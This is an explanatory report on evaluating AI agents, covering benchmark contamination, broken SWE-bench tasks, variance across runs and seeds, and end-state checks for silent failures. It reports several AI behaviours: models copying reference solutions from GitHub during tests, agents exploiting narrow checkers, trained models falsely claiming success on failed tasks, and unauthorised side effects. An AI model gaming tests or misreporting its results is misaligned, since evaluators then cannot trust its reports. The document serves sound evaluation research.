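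EvoMAS also carries successful designs and notes from one test task to the next. Turning this off lowered its accuracy on a set of reasoning problems from 49.1% to 40.4%, compared with 36.6% for a single agent, so most of its gain over the single agent came from experience gathered during the test. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) argues that comparisons should separate improvements that carry over to new tasks from discoveries about the tasks in the test. The airline's team can do this by freezing the agent, its harness and any memory before testing.

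Santos's VAT pilot couldn't rule out that its two-worker design did better because it used more tokens. That design got 83.0% of cases right using 14,590 tokens per case, and a single agent got 75.5% right using 11,899. Santos then gave the single agent longer instructions, worked examples and space for notes, which raised its use to 13,230 tokens and its accuracy to 76.5%. The two-worker design was still 6.5 points ahead, but the 95% interval ran from 2.5 points behind to 16.5 ahead. Following a rule fixed in advance, Santos reported that the larger budget could explain the advantage. The single agent had gained only 1 point with the extra tokens, which makes that explanation less likely.

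The pilot had 40 cases, each run five times per design. Santos estimates that a full study would need about 90 cases, but that estimate assumes a larger effect, relative to the variation between cases, than this comparison showed. Detecting the measured 6.5-point gap with 80% probability would take about 200 cases. The result also doesn't show what the single agent could have done with more attempts, because the extra tokens went into a longer prompt.

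The matched comparison almost failed because Santos's software at first skipped the step that enlarged the single agent's prompt. Santos found the mistake and repeated those runs. Before comparing results, the airline's team should check how many tokens each arm actually used, because that number can differ from the planned budget.

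## Ruling out contamination and leaked test material

The airline's trained agent may also score higher because of contamination, the exposure of a model to test material before the test. If its training data included one of the test bookings, the agent could have memorized which Thursday flight the customer ends up on and could make the change without a working flight search. This would look like recovery, because the agent finishes the task while the search is down.

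Several kinds of material can leak, and they raise the score in different ways.

| What leaks | Airline example | How it raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The customer's request and booking are in the training data | The agent already knows facts it should look up |
| Reference solutions | A teacher model's example run ends with the right flight | The agent repeats the answer without recovering |
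| Fault templates | Training and test use the same wording for a false "success" | The agent recognises the wording, not the problem |
| Checking rules | The agent learns that the checker reads only the date | The agent sets the date and neglects the payment |
| Test results | The team tries 20 versions on the test set and keeps the best | The team picks a version that got lucky |

The last kind can occur without any leak into the training data. If 20 versions all have a true success rate of 60%, and their scores on 400 runs each vary independently, the best one will score about 64.6% on average. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that the same thing happens to harnesses. Developers who keep each change that raises the score are fitting the harness to the test, even if the model never changes.

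### Leaks in one arm and leaks in both

Both of the airline's agents come from the same base model. If that model was trained on the test tasks before the team started, and this adds 5 points to each agent's score, the difference between the scores is still correct. But if only the robustness training included the tasks, the whole effect of the leak counts as a gain from robustness training.

Leaked test material can raise scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on worked solutions. Clean training data raised its average score on six benchmarks by 11.3 points, and adding solutions to half of the test questions raised it by another 8.8. Anyone comparing only the scores before and after training would have credited the whole gain of about 20 points to training.

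A leak can still spoil the comparison when it reaches both agents. If both remember the answers to 95% of the tasks, training can raise the score by at most 5 points. An agent that remembers the right flight also doesn't need to search for it, so breaking the search doesn't test whether the agent can recover, and both agents look robust.

Training can also make leaked test material raise an agent's scores when it had little effect before. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, gave four small models 25 billion tokens of extra pretraining, with or without five copies of two benchmarks' test questions near the start. By the end, the leak made almost no difference to the scores. They then trained both versions further on clean data, and the contaminated models scored more than 2 points higher than the clean ones in nearly every case. In a before-and-after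 test of a contaminated model, this extra gain would look like a benefit of training, even though no new test questions had leaked in between.

Training can raise a model's test score even when it teaches the model nothing. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. Its accuracy rose noticeably on MATH-500 but not reliably on newly generated arithmetic problems. Memorization explained only part of the apparent gain, since the model also got used to the prompt format.

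### Preparing the test set

The team should fix the tasks, answers, fault schedules and checking rules before it collects any training data, and record the date. For tasks from public sources, Jarmak's rule is to use only those whose original material first became public after the model's training cutoff. A problem published in May is too old for a model with a June cutoff, even if a benchmark adds it in September. Cutoff dates aren't fully reliable, because companies don't always say whether later fine-tuning used newer data.

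The team usually can't search the base model's pretraining data, but it can search everything it added itself, including any runs written by a teacher model. It should look for booking numbers, customer requests and error messages from the test, and for close paraphrases of them. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) points out that a teacher that has memorised public problems can pass them on through the "new" examples it writes.

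Next, the team can check whether the model has memorized the test tasks. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It never did so on a newer set of problems. The airline could show each agent half of a customer's request, without giving it any tools, and see whether it supplies the rest or names the right flight. Repeating this with fresh tasks would show how often an agent succeeds by guessing.

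A model's recall of test material is good evidence of a leak, but a probe that finds nothing is only weak evidence against one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the best detector initially scored 89% at separating leaked questions from unseen ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Reinforcement learning on clean data then made the leaks harder to detect, yet the contaminated model still scored 5 points higher than the clean one.

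Another check is to compare the agents' successful solutions with the reference solutions. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) did this for tasks that involved reorganising code. The average overlap in added lines, where 1 means identical, was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. These scores are evidence against widespread copying, but a model could remember how to solve a problem and still write the code differently. If the team drops tasks that an agent seems to remember, it should drop them from every arm.

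The fresh tasks should match the old ones in kind of request, number of steps and faults. Similar averages aren't enough, because one set could mix very easy and very hard tasks while the other has only moderate ones. It also helps to have someone who hasn't seen the answer do each task from the customer's request alone, to see whether the request contains everything needed to pass the checker.

Finally, the team should limit how often it looks at the test results. Jarmak recommends setting some tasks aside before development starts, deciding in advance when to use them, and logging every use. If developers study the failures and revise the agent, those tasks become development data and the team needs new ones.

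### Comparing gains on public and fresh tasks

Suppose 75 of the airline's 100 tasks came from a public benchmark, and the team wrote the other 25 itself and kept them private. With four fault schedules per task, the results could look like this:

| Tasks | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public (300 runs per agent) | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| Fresh, matched (100 runs per agent) | 60% | 64% | 4 points |
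| All (400 runs per agent) | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

The difference between the two gains, called a difference of differences, is

$$(72-60)-(64-60)=8\text{ points}$$

The 8-point difference could come from memory, from the public tasks being easier to improve on, or from chance. With the variance from the earlier matching example, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +19 points. The team would need about 590 matched pairs of runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point difference.

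In the quantum field theory study, reinforcement learning raised a small model's scores about as much on a private benchmark (5.7 points) as on two sets of problems that might have leaked (5.6 and 5.9 points). A leak is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

The difference of differences can also understate the leak's effect. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, reinforcement learning improved the contaminated models on both the leaked benchmarks and related ones that hadn't leaked. Subtracting the gain on the related benchmarks would remove part of the leak's effect. However, one of the related benchmarks consisted of edited versions of the leaked questions, so it wasn't entirely new to the models.

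### Telling memory from difficulty

In the airline example, the untrained agent could have scored 60% on both sets even if the public tasks were harder, because it may have already remembered some of their answers. To check, the team can give both sets to a model whose training ended before the public tasks appeared, then train that model on data that excludes those tasks. If the model starts with equal scores on both sets and improves equally on them, a difference in difficulty is unlikely.

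The most direct way to test whether public tasks leaked into the robustness training is to remove them from the training data and train again. If the gain on public tasks falls from 12 points to about 4, the leak probably explains the difference. If it stays at 12, the cause could be difficulty or something the base model had already memorized.

Testers can also disguise the tasks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They first revealed each problem description piece by piece, without the code, and looked for correct details that the model couldn't have got from the prompt. Every model they tested recalled such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

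The researchers then renamed files and functions, reordered and rewrote some of the code, and reworded the problem, without changing what the program did. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change, while rewording the problem lowered success by at most 2 points. The airline therefore can't rely on rephrasing the customer's request to make an old task new.

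To find out whether the disguise made tasks harder in general, Chen and colleagues also applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of these with or without the disguise, whereas its score on the older tasks had dropped from 46.8% to 35.6%. This suggests that the model remembered solutions to some older tasks, but 17.27% is only 19 tasks. A proportional drop would have been four or five tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The disguise also kept the model from using its general familiarity with well-known projects, which is different from remembering a solution.

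### What happened to SWE-bench

SWE-bench began in 2023 as a set of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, with hidden tests to check the agent's fix. Some tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which it released in August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*).

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. In 18.8%, they checked for extra features, and the remaining defective tasks (5.1%) had other problems. These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose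 tasks that models often failed. The roughly 82 defective tasks it found make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

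The leaks and the defective tests made each other worse. One hidden test required a parameter called "edit_only" that wasn't in the task description. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. An agent that wrote a correct fix without knowing about the parameter would have failed. The airline would have the same problem if its checker accepted only one of two equally suitable Thursday flights, because an agent that had seen the answer would know which one to pick.

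OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had described the benchmark as resistant to contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, after an AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and human engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, while others let incomplete fixes pass. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

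In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and retired 89, leaving 642. For 223 of the tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, so the 480 repaired or retired tasks don't show that two thirds of the original set was unusable.

They also found that agents could look up the answers during the test. One frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks once GitHub was blocked. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The new version cuts agents off from the internet and removes the fixes from those histories. The airline should likewise make sure its agents can't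 find the answers in old logs or another part of the test database.

The best system now solves 99.4% of the tasks, so a better one could gain at most 0.6 points. A harder set of 51 tasks leaves weaker systems more room to improve, with scores as low as 52.9%. The solutions were also public before the tested models came out. As Dan and colleagues acknowledge, their rules stop agents from looking up the answers but can't stop models from memorising them in training.

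### What private tasks can guarantee

Keeping tasks private is the most direct protection against contamination. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), engineers wrote 100 new change requests, nearly all for public software projects, and didn't publish their solutions. The researchers released 24 tasks and kept 76 private. They also compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates.

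A model can't have learned these solutions from public sources before the engineers wrote them, but it may know the projects' code well. The protection also weakens with use. Researchers who test a model through a company's online service send the company the task text. The airline can avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but repeated testing still lets developers adapt to tasks they have never read.

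Private tasks can also contain errors that outsiders can't find. OpenAI could audit the SWE-bench tests because it had access to them. Vrdoljak and colleagues require each grader to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to an unchanged project. They also confirmed that the grader accepts a different correct solution for 35 tasks and rejects a deliberate cheat for 30 tasks. An airline could test its checker in the same way, by confirming that it accepts a booking on a second suitable flight and rejects one with the right date but a duplicate payment.

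In a robustness test, the faults have to stay private as well as the tasks. Besides holding out whole fault types, the team should write the test's error messages and altered values separately from those used in training.

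## Repeating runs and measuring consistency

Even with private tasks and faults, the airline's two agents would probably score differently if the team reran the whole test. Before crediting a 10-point gain to training, the team has to know how much the scores vary when the agents stay the same. This variation has several sources, and each takes a different kind of repetition to measure.

| Source | Airline example | How to measure it |
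|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The agent starts with a different search | Run the same task and fault schedule again |
| Environment | A busy server makes a call slow enough to time out | Repeat runs at different times and server loads |
| Simulated user | The model playing the customer gives the booking number in one run and forgets it in another | Compare with runs that use a scripted customer |
| Grader | A judge accepts "the change should now be in place" once and rejects it the next time | Grade the same saved runs twice |
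| Choice of tasks | The test happens to include many easy date changes | Compare results across tasks |
| Training seed | A second round of the same training produces an agent that checks bookings less often | Train the agent again |

Setting a model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most likely next word, doesn't make an agent repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models in two harnesses, at their usual temperature and at 0. Each combination was run ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In all six pairings of model and harness, scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the usual setting.

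The remaining randomness comes from details such as how a server rounds numbers and groups requests. A tiny difference can change one word, and every later step depends on that word. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Temperature 0 can also change the agent's success rate. In one harness, it lowered the rate for DeepSWE-preview, a programming model, from 31.4% to 20.4%. The airline should therefore test at the setting it will use in service.

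Variation between repeated runs can be larger than the effect of changing the agent. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks under 432 combinations of model, instructions, time limit and other settings, with five runs of each. On the three tasks in their main analysis, about 54% of the variation in scores was between runs with identical settings, even after they excluded runs in which the agent made no real attempt.

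### Repeating the training

Rerunning a trained agent doesn't show whether the same training would produce a similar agent again. In *From Acting to Learning* (2026), two stored agents got exactly the same success rates and step counts when the researchers retested them. The researchers also repeated four training runs with the same seeds, settings and chips. All four produced different agents, and success rates changed by 0, +1.6, −1.6 and −4.7 points.

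The rate of silent failures may vary much more between training runs than the success rate does. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, changing only the random seed. The training rewarded right answers and ignored whether the model admitted failure. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures and falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of them.

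Before this training, the model admitted 67.7% of its failures. Ten of the trained models admitted theirs more often than that and ten less often, so a team that trained only once could have reported a change in either direction. Feng and colleagues also restarted training from its halfway point ten times, changing only the later random draws. In the most variable of eight such tests, the ten models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

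One proposed explanation is that a behavior varies when the training doesn't determine when it should occur. The harmless phrase "Thanks for the question" appeared in 0% to 90% of answers when nothing in the prompt called for it. When a marker in each prompt showed whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly by the end of training. These were small models solving puzzles without tools, but an airline that trains an agent by rewarding only correct bookings also leaves to chance whether the agent reports its failures honestly.

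Some studies find much less variation between training runs. In *DAGent* (2026), the success rates of research agents trained from three seeds had a standard deviation below 1.6 points. Three seeds give a poor estimate, though, and a measured standard deviation of 1.6 is compatible with a true one of about 10. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found that robot controllers trained from different seeds on the same number of demonstrations differed no more than expected by chance. But it tested them in blocks of ten attempts, and two blocks had to differ by about six successes for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

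If the airline only wants to know whether to use the agent it has already trained, it can test that agent repeatedly without retraining. If it wants to claim that the training method reduces errors, it has to train several agents per arm and report each one's results, because the same method can produce very different gains. In Sakib's experiment, the lead on trained faults ranged from 1 to 10 points across three seeds.

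### pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how predictable they are. Let $p_t$ be an agent's chance of success on task $t$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. Three measures describe what happens over repeated attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right]$$

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t^k$$

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t(2p_t-1)^2$$

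The first is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and the second is the chance that all $k$ succeed. $C$ is outcome consistency, which is 1 if each task has the same result on every run and 0 if each task has an even chance of success.

| Agent | Success rate | pass@4 | pass^4 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always solves the same 70% of tasks | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
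| Solves every task with probability 0.7 | 70% | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Always fails | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Retrying doesn't help an agent that always solves the same tasks and fails the rest, but an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task will almost always solve a given task within four attempts. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so consistency means little without the success rate. Training that raised success on every task from 10% to 50% would lower consistency from 0.64 to 0, even though it would make the agent much more useful.

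The team doesn't know $p_t$ and has to estimate it from $n$ runs, of which $c_t$ succeed. Putting the observed success rate straight into the formulas gives biased results. The unbiased estimates count the possible selections of $k$ runs from the $n$:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_t}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\frac{\binom{c_t}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

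If three of five runs succeed, three of the ten possible pairs contain two successes and nine contain at least one. The estimates for $k=2$ are therefore 0.3 for pass^k and 0.9 for pass@k. Treating 3/5 as the true probability of success would instead give 0.36 and 0.84.

Consistency also has an unbiased estimate, because $(2p-1)^2$ is twice the chance that two runs agree, minus 1. The team can count the pairs of runs that agree:

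$$\widehat{C}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left[2\,\frac{\binom{c_t}{2}+\binom{n-c_t}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}-1\right]$$

The simpler method of squaring $2c_t/n-1$ overstates consistency by $4p_t(1-p_t)/n$ on average. With five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would score 0.2 instead of 0. When agents face injected faults, the repeated runs should use the same task and fault schedule, because otherwise differences in the faults will look like inconsistency in the agent.

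These measures differ widely for real agents. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview, run in one harness, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose each agent makes $n$ passes through all the tasks, and its scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ from pass to pass. The difference between the two agents' average scores then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To get such a result 80% of the time, the true difference $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for $n$ gives

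$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The median $\sigma$ in the 60,000 runs was 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point improvement therefore takes about 9 passes per agent (15.68 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8), and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. With 500 tasks per pass, those are 4,500 and 18,000 attempts per agent. Many published comparisons use one pass, which gives the difference a standard error of 2.1 points, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence.

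An agent's consistency determines how much its score varies between passes. If runs of different tasks are independent, the variance over $N$ tasks is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-C}{4N}$$

For the airline's 400 combinations of task and fault schedule, a consistency of 0.5 gives a $\sigma$ of about 1.8 points. One pass is then enough to detect a 10-point gain on these exact tasks, but detecting a 2-point gain would take 13 passes.

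The same formula gives the number of agents to train, where $\sigma$ is now the variation between training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With that much variation, a team needs 16 trained models per arm to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain. If the airline's silent failure rate varied as much between runs, detecting an 8-point rise would take about seven agents per arm.

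### Why runs of the same task aren't independent

If an agent succeeds on a task once, it will probably succeed on it again, so a second run of that task adds less information than a run of a new one. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how strong this tendency is. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

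Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of one task. The agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks has an ICC of 1, and the one that solves each task with probability 0.7 has an ICC of 0. For an agent that always fails, both variances are 0, so the ICC is undefined.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two search agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. On the hardest questions, the GPT-4o agent got 6.6% right with an ICC of 0.304, and the GPT-5 agent got 44.2% right with an ICC of 0.629. GPT-5 was more consistent by ICC, but these figures imply an outcome consistency of about 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, which reverses the order. Outcome consistency is higher for GPT-4o because it failed nearly every time, whereas the ICC compares the variation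 within tasks with the total variation expected at each agent's success rate.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. That rule seems too strict. Suppose an agent always solves half its tasks and never solves the others, and training lets it solve the others half the time. Its success rate rises from 50% to 75%, a real gain that enough runs would confirm, but its ICC drops from 1 to 0.33.

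Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent makes a result look more precise than it is. With $m$ runs per task and an intraclass correlation of ICC, the true variance of the average is $1+(m-1)\times\text{ICC}$ times the variance calculated by assuming independence. For 100 tasks with four runs each and an ICC of 0.5, this factor is 2.5, so the 400 runs give only as much precision as 160 independent runs.

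A common way to allow for this is to resample by task. The team draws 100 tasks at random from its 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all of both agents' runs on each drawn task, then calculates the difference in success rates. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as its interval. In the earlier matched comparison, the interval for the 10-point gain ran from 5.2 to 14.8 points. If the differences between agents had an ICC of 0.2 within tasks, the interval would widen to 3.9 to 16.1 points.

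This method is less reliable when there are few units to resample. Jarmak describes reinforcement learning experiments with fewer than ten runs where the method gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of 5%. An airline with five trained agents per arm should be careful about resampling those agents.

In an example from Jarmak, one configuration of a programming agent beat another by 0.054 on five tasks, largely because of a 0.300 lead on one of them. After three runs per configuration, the overall lead fell to 0.0035, with an interval that included zero, and the difference on that one task was exactly zero. Jarmak averaged the three runs of each task before the analysis, so it had five paired results instead of fifteen.

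### More tasks or more repeats

Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of an agent's average score over $n$ tasks with $m$ runs each:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

If the total number of runs, $nm$, is fixed, only adding tasks can lower the variance. For 400 runs, a 70% success rate and an ICC of 0.5, the standard errors are as follows.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
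|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 1 | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 20 | 7.4 points |

New tasks therefore improve an estimate of the success rate more than repeats do, but the team needs at least two runs per task to measure consistency and at least $k$ to estimate pass^k. Repeats are also useful when good tasks are hard to write, or when the team cares only about a fixed set of tasks. In that case, differences between tasks don't add uncertainty, and the standard error for 400 runs would be 1.6 points however the team divided them. The sample sizes of 9 and 36 passes also assume a fixed set, so a gain measured with them may not carry over to new tasks. When the team compares two agents on the same tasks, $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the training effect across tasks, because the tasks' shared difficulty cancels out.

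A claim about a training method has to allow for seeds as well. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared two designs for agents that navigate simulated maps, training both from the same 30 seeds. It separated the variation between seeds, between maps, between combinations of the two, and between repeated tests. For $s$ seeds, $n$ tasks and $m$ runs of each, the variance of the average under this model is

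$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{s}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed×task}}}{sn}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{snm}$$

Extra repeats reduce only the last term. If a team trains only one agent per arm, it can't tell how much of the result is due to the training seed, however many times it runs each agent.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails because the task is hard or because something went wrong in that run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies programs designed to predict, during a run, whether the agent will fail. Researchers usually evaluate these programs by AUROC, the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

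In one example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that assigns each run its task's failure rate scores 0.9 over the 20 runs, but it can't identify which attempts at either task will fail. On 80,036 programming runs, a similar predictor that used no information from the current run scored 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks. A predictor that used the first five turns of each run scored 0.686 overall and 0.543 within tasks.

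If an airline finds more tool calls in its agent's failed runs, the reason may be that complicated bookings need more calls. To find out what went wrong, the team should compare successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same booking and fault schedule.

The team should also use the same number of repeats in every arm. With $r$ runs of a task that the agent solves with probability $q$, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is $1-q^r-(1-q)^r$. For $q=0.9$, that is 18% with two runs and 41% with five, so an agent can appear less reliable only because the team tested it more often. Runs can also move between the visible, silent and needless-stop classes by chance, even when the agent hasn't changed.

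### Why rare failures need more runs

A test large enough to measure the success rate can be far too small to measure the rate of a serious failure that happens once in a hundred runs. In 400 runs, a team would expect to see four such failures. If it saw exactly four, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.3% to 2.5%. If it saw none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%.

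The table shows how many independent runs each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting a change.

| Change | Runs per arm |
|---|---:|
| Success rises from 60% to 70% | about 350 |
| Silent failures double from 7% to 14% | about 300 |
| Double payments double from 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| Double payments double from 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Each doubling matters just as much to the customers it affects, but the rarer failure produces far fewer events to count. Repeating the same tasks would push these numbers higher. The team needs fewer runs if it tests more often in the conditions where double payments are likely, such as time-outs after a charge, and reweights the results to the normal mix. It should also report the number of events, because "the rate doubled" could mean that one case became two.

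### Whether newer agents are more reliable

The broadest study of these questions is by Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, and their twelve measures fall into four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same.
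- **Robustness:** how well success holds up under tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than failures, and a Brier score that combines the two.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to take the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Their stated confidence came to match their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA it didn't get better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

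The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with safety reported separately. A critic could object that equal weighting gives outcome consistency only a ninth of the total, the same as consistency in the time and money used. Consistency in the choice and order of actions also counts for a ninth, which could penalize an agent that finds a different route when a tool fails. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that these choices are subjective and that users may want to drop or reweight some measures.

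Most models already scored close to the maximum of 1 on two robustness measures, tool faults and changed formats. These measures make up two ninths of the overall score, so that part could hardly rise however much the models improved.

The agents may also have seen fewer tool faults than the test settings suggest. The test was set to inject a fault into 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode, the injector itself then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens for 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of injected faults, or about 2% of calls. If the experiments followed this code, the agents may have scored high partly because they rarely saw an error.

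The reliability measures aren't fully separate from accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues designed them to be. Predictability enters the total only through the Brier score. An agent that always reported its average success rate as its confidence would score 0.75 if it succeeded half the time and 0.91 if it succeeded 90% of the time. Outcome consistency can fall as accuracy rises, as when an agent goes from nearly always failing to succeeding half the time. Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability could therefore come from the formulas.

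The consistency figures have two further weaknesses. The published formula is the simple one, which overstates consistency. With five runs, it does so most for the most erratic agents, which makes the models look more alike. Second, only the non-reasoning models ran at temperature 0, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of the reasoning models.

These objections mostly concern the overall score and how fast it rose. They don't account for the low outcome consistency, because the formula's bias makes agents look more consistent than they are.

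## Finding silent failures with an independent check

All the counts in the airline's table depend on knowing which runs really succeeded. The agent's own report can't show this, because that report is false in a silent failure.

### Checking the final state

The usual method is an end-state check, a test of the records after a run. The team writes down what the booking database should contain after the task, and a program compares this with the real database field by field. If the task is to move a flight booking from Tuesday to Thursday, the fields would include the date, flight, passenger, fare and payment. Confirming that a Thursday booking exists isn't enough, because the record could be incomplete. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes an invoice that exists but lacks required fields because the service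 carried out only part of the request.

The program should also compare the rest of the database with a copy from before the run, in case the agent changed someone else's booking. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, checks runs this way. It lists every field that differs from the task's reference state, and catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated records. The agent can take any route to the right result, which matters in a robustness test because recovering from a fault often requires an unusual one.

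Some actions, such as emailing the wrong person, leave no trace in the database. To catch these, the team needs a log of the tool calls and a list of what the customer authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) used such lists for office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 12.8% of successful runs.

The check must only read data, so that repeating it is harmless. It must also allow for delays, because a database can show the old booking for a while after a change. Mansoor and colleagues therefore let a check return "unknown" as well as true or false. The airline's checker could wait and read the booking again before counting a failure.

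Sometimes the database that a run leaves behind is unusable. In the τ-bench study with the scoring fault, the scorer had overwritten it with the reference solution. Chen recovered the results by replaying each run's recorded tool calls on a clean copy. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals, which is good evidence that the replay was accurate. The correction lowered the four agents' success rates by different amounts, from 24 to 34 points, so subtracting the same amount from each score would not have repaired the comparison.

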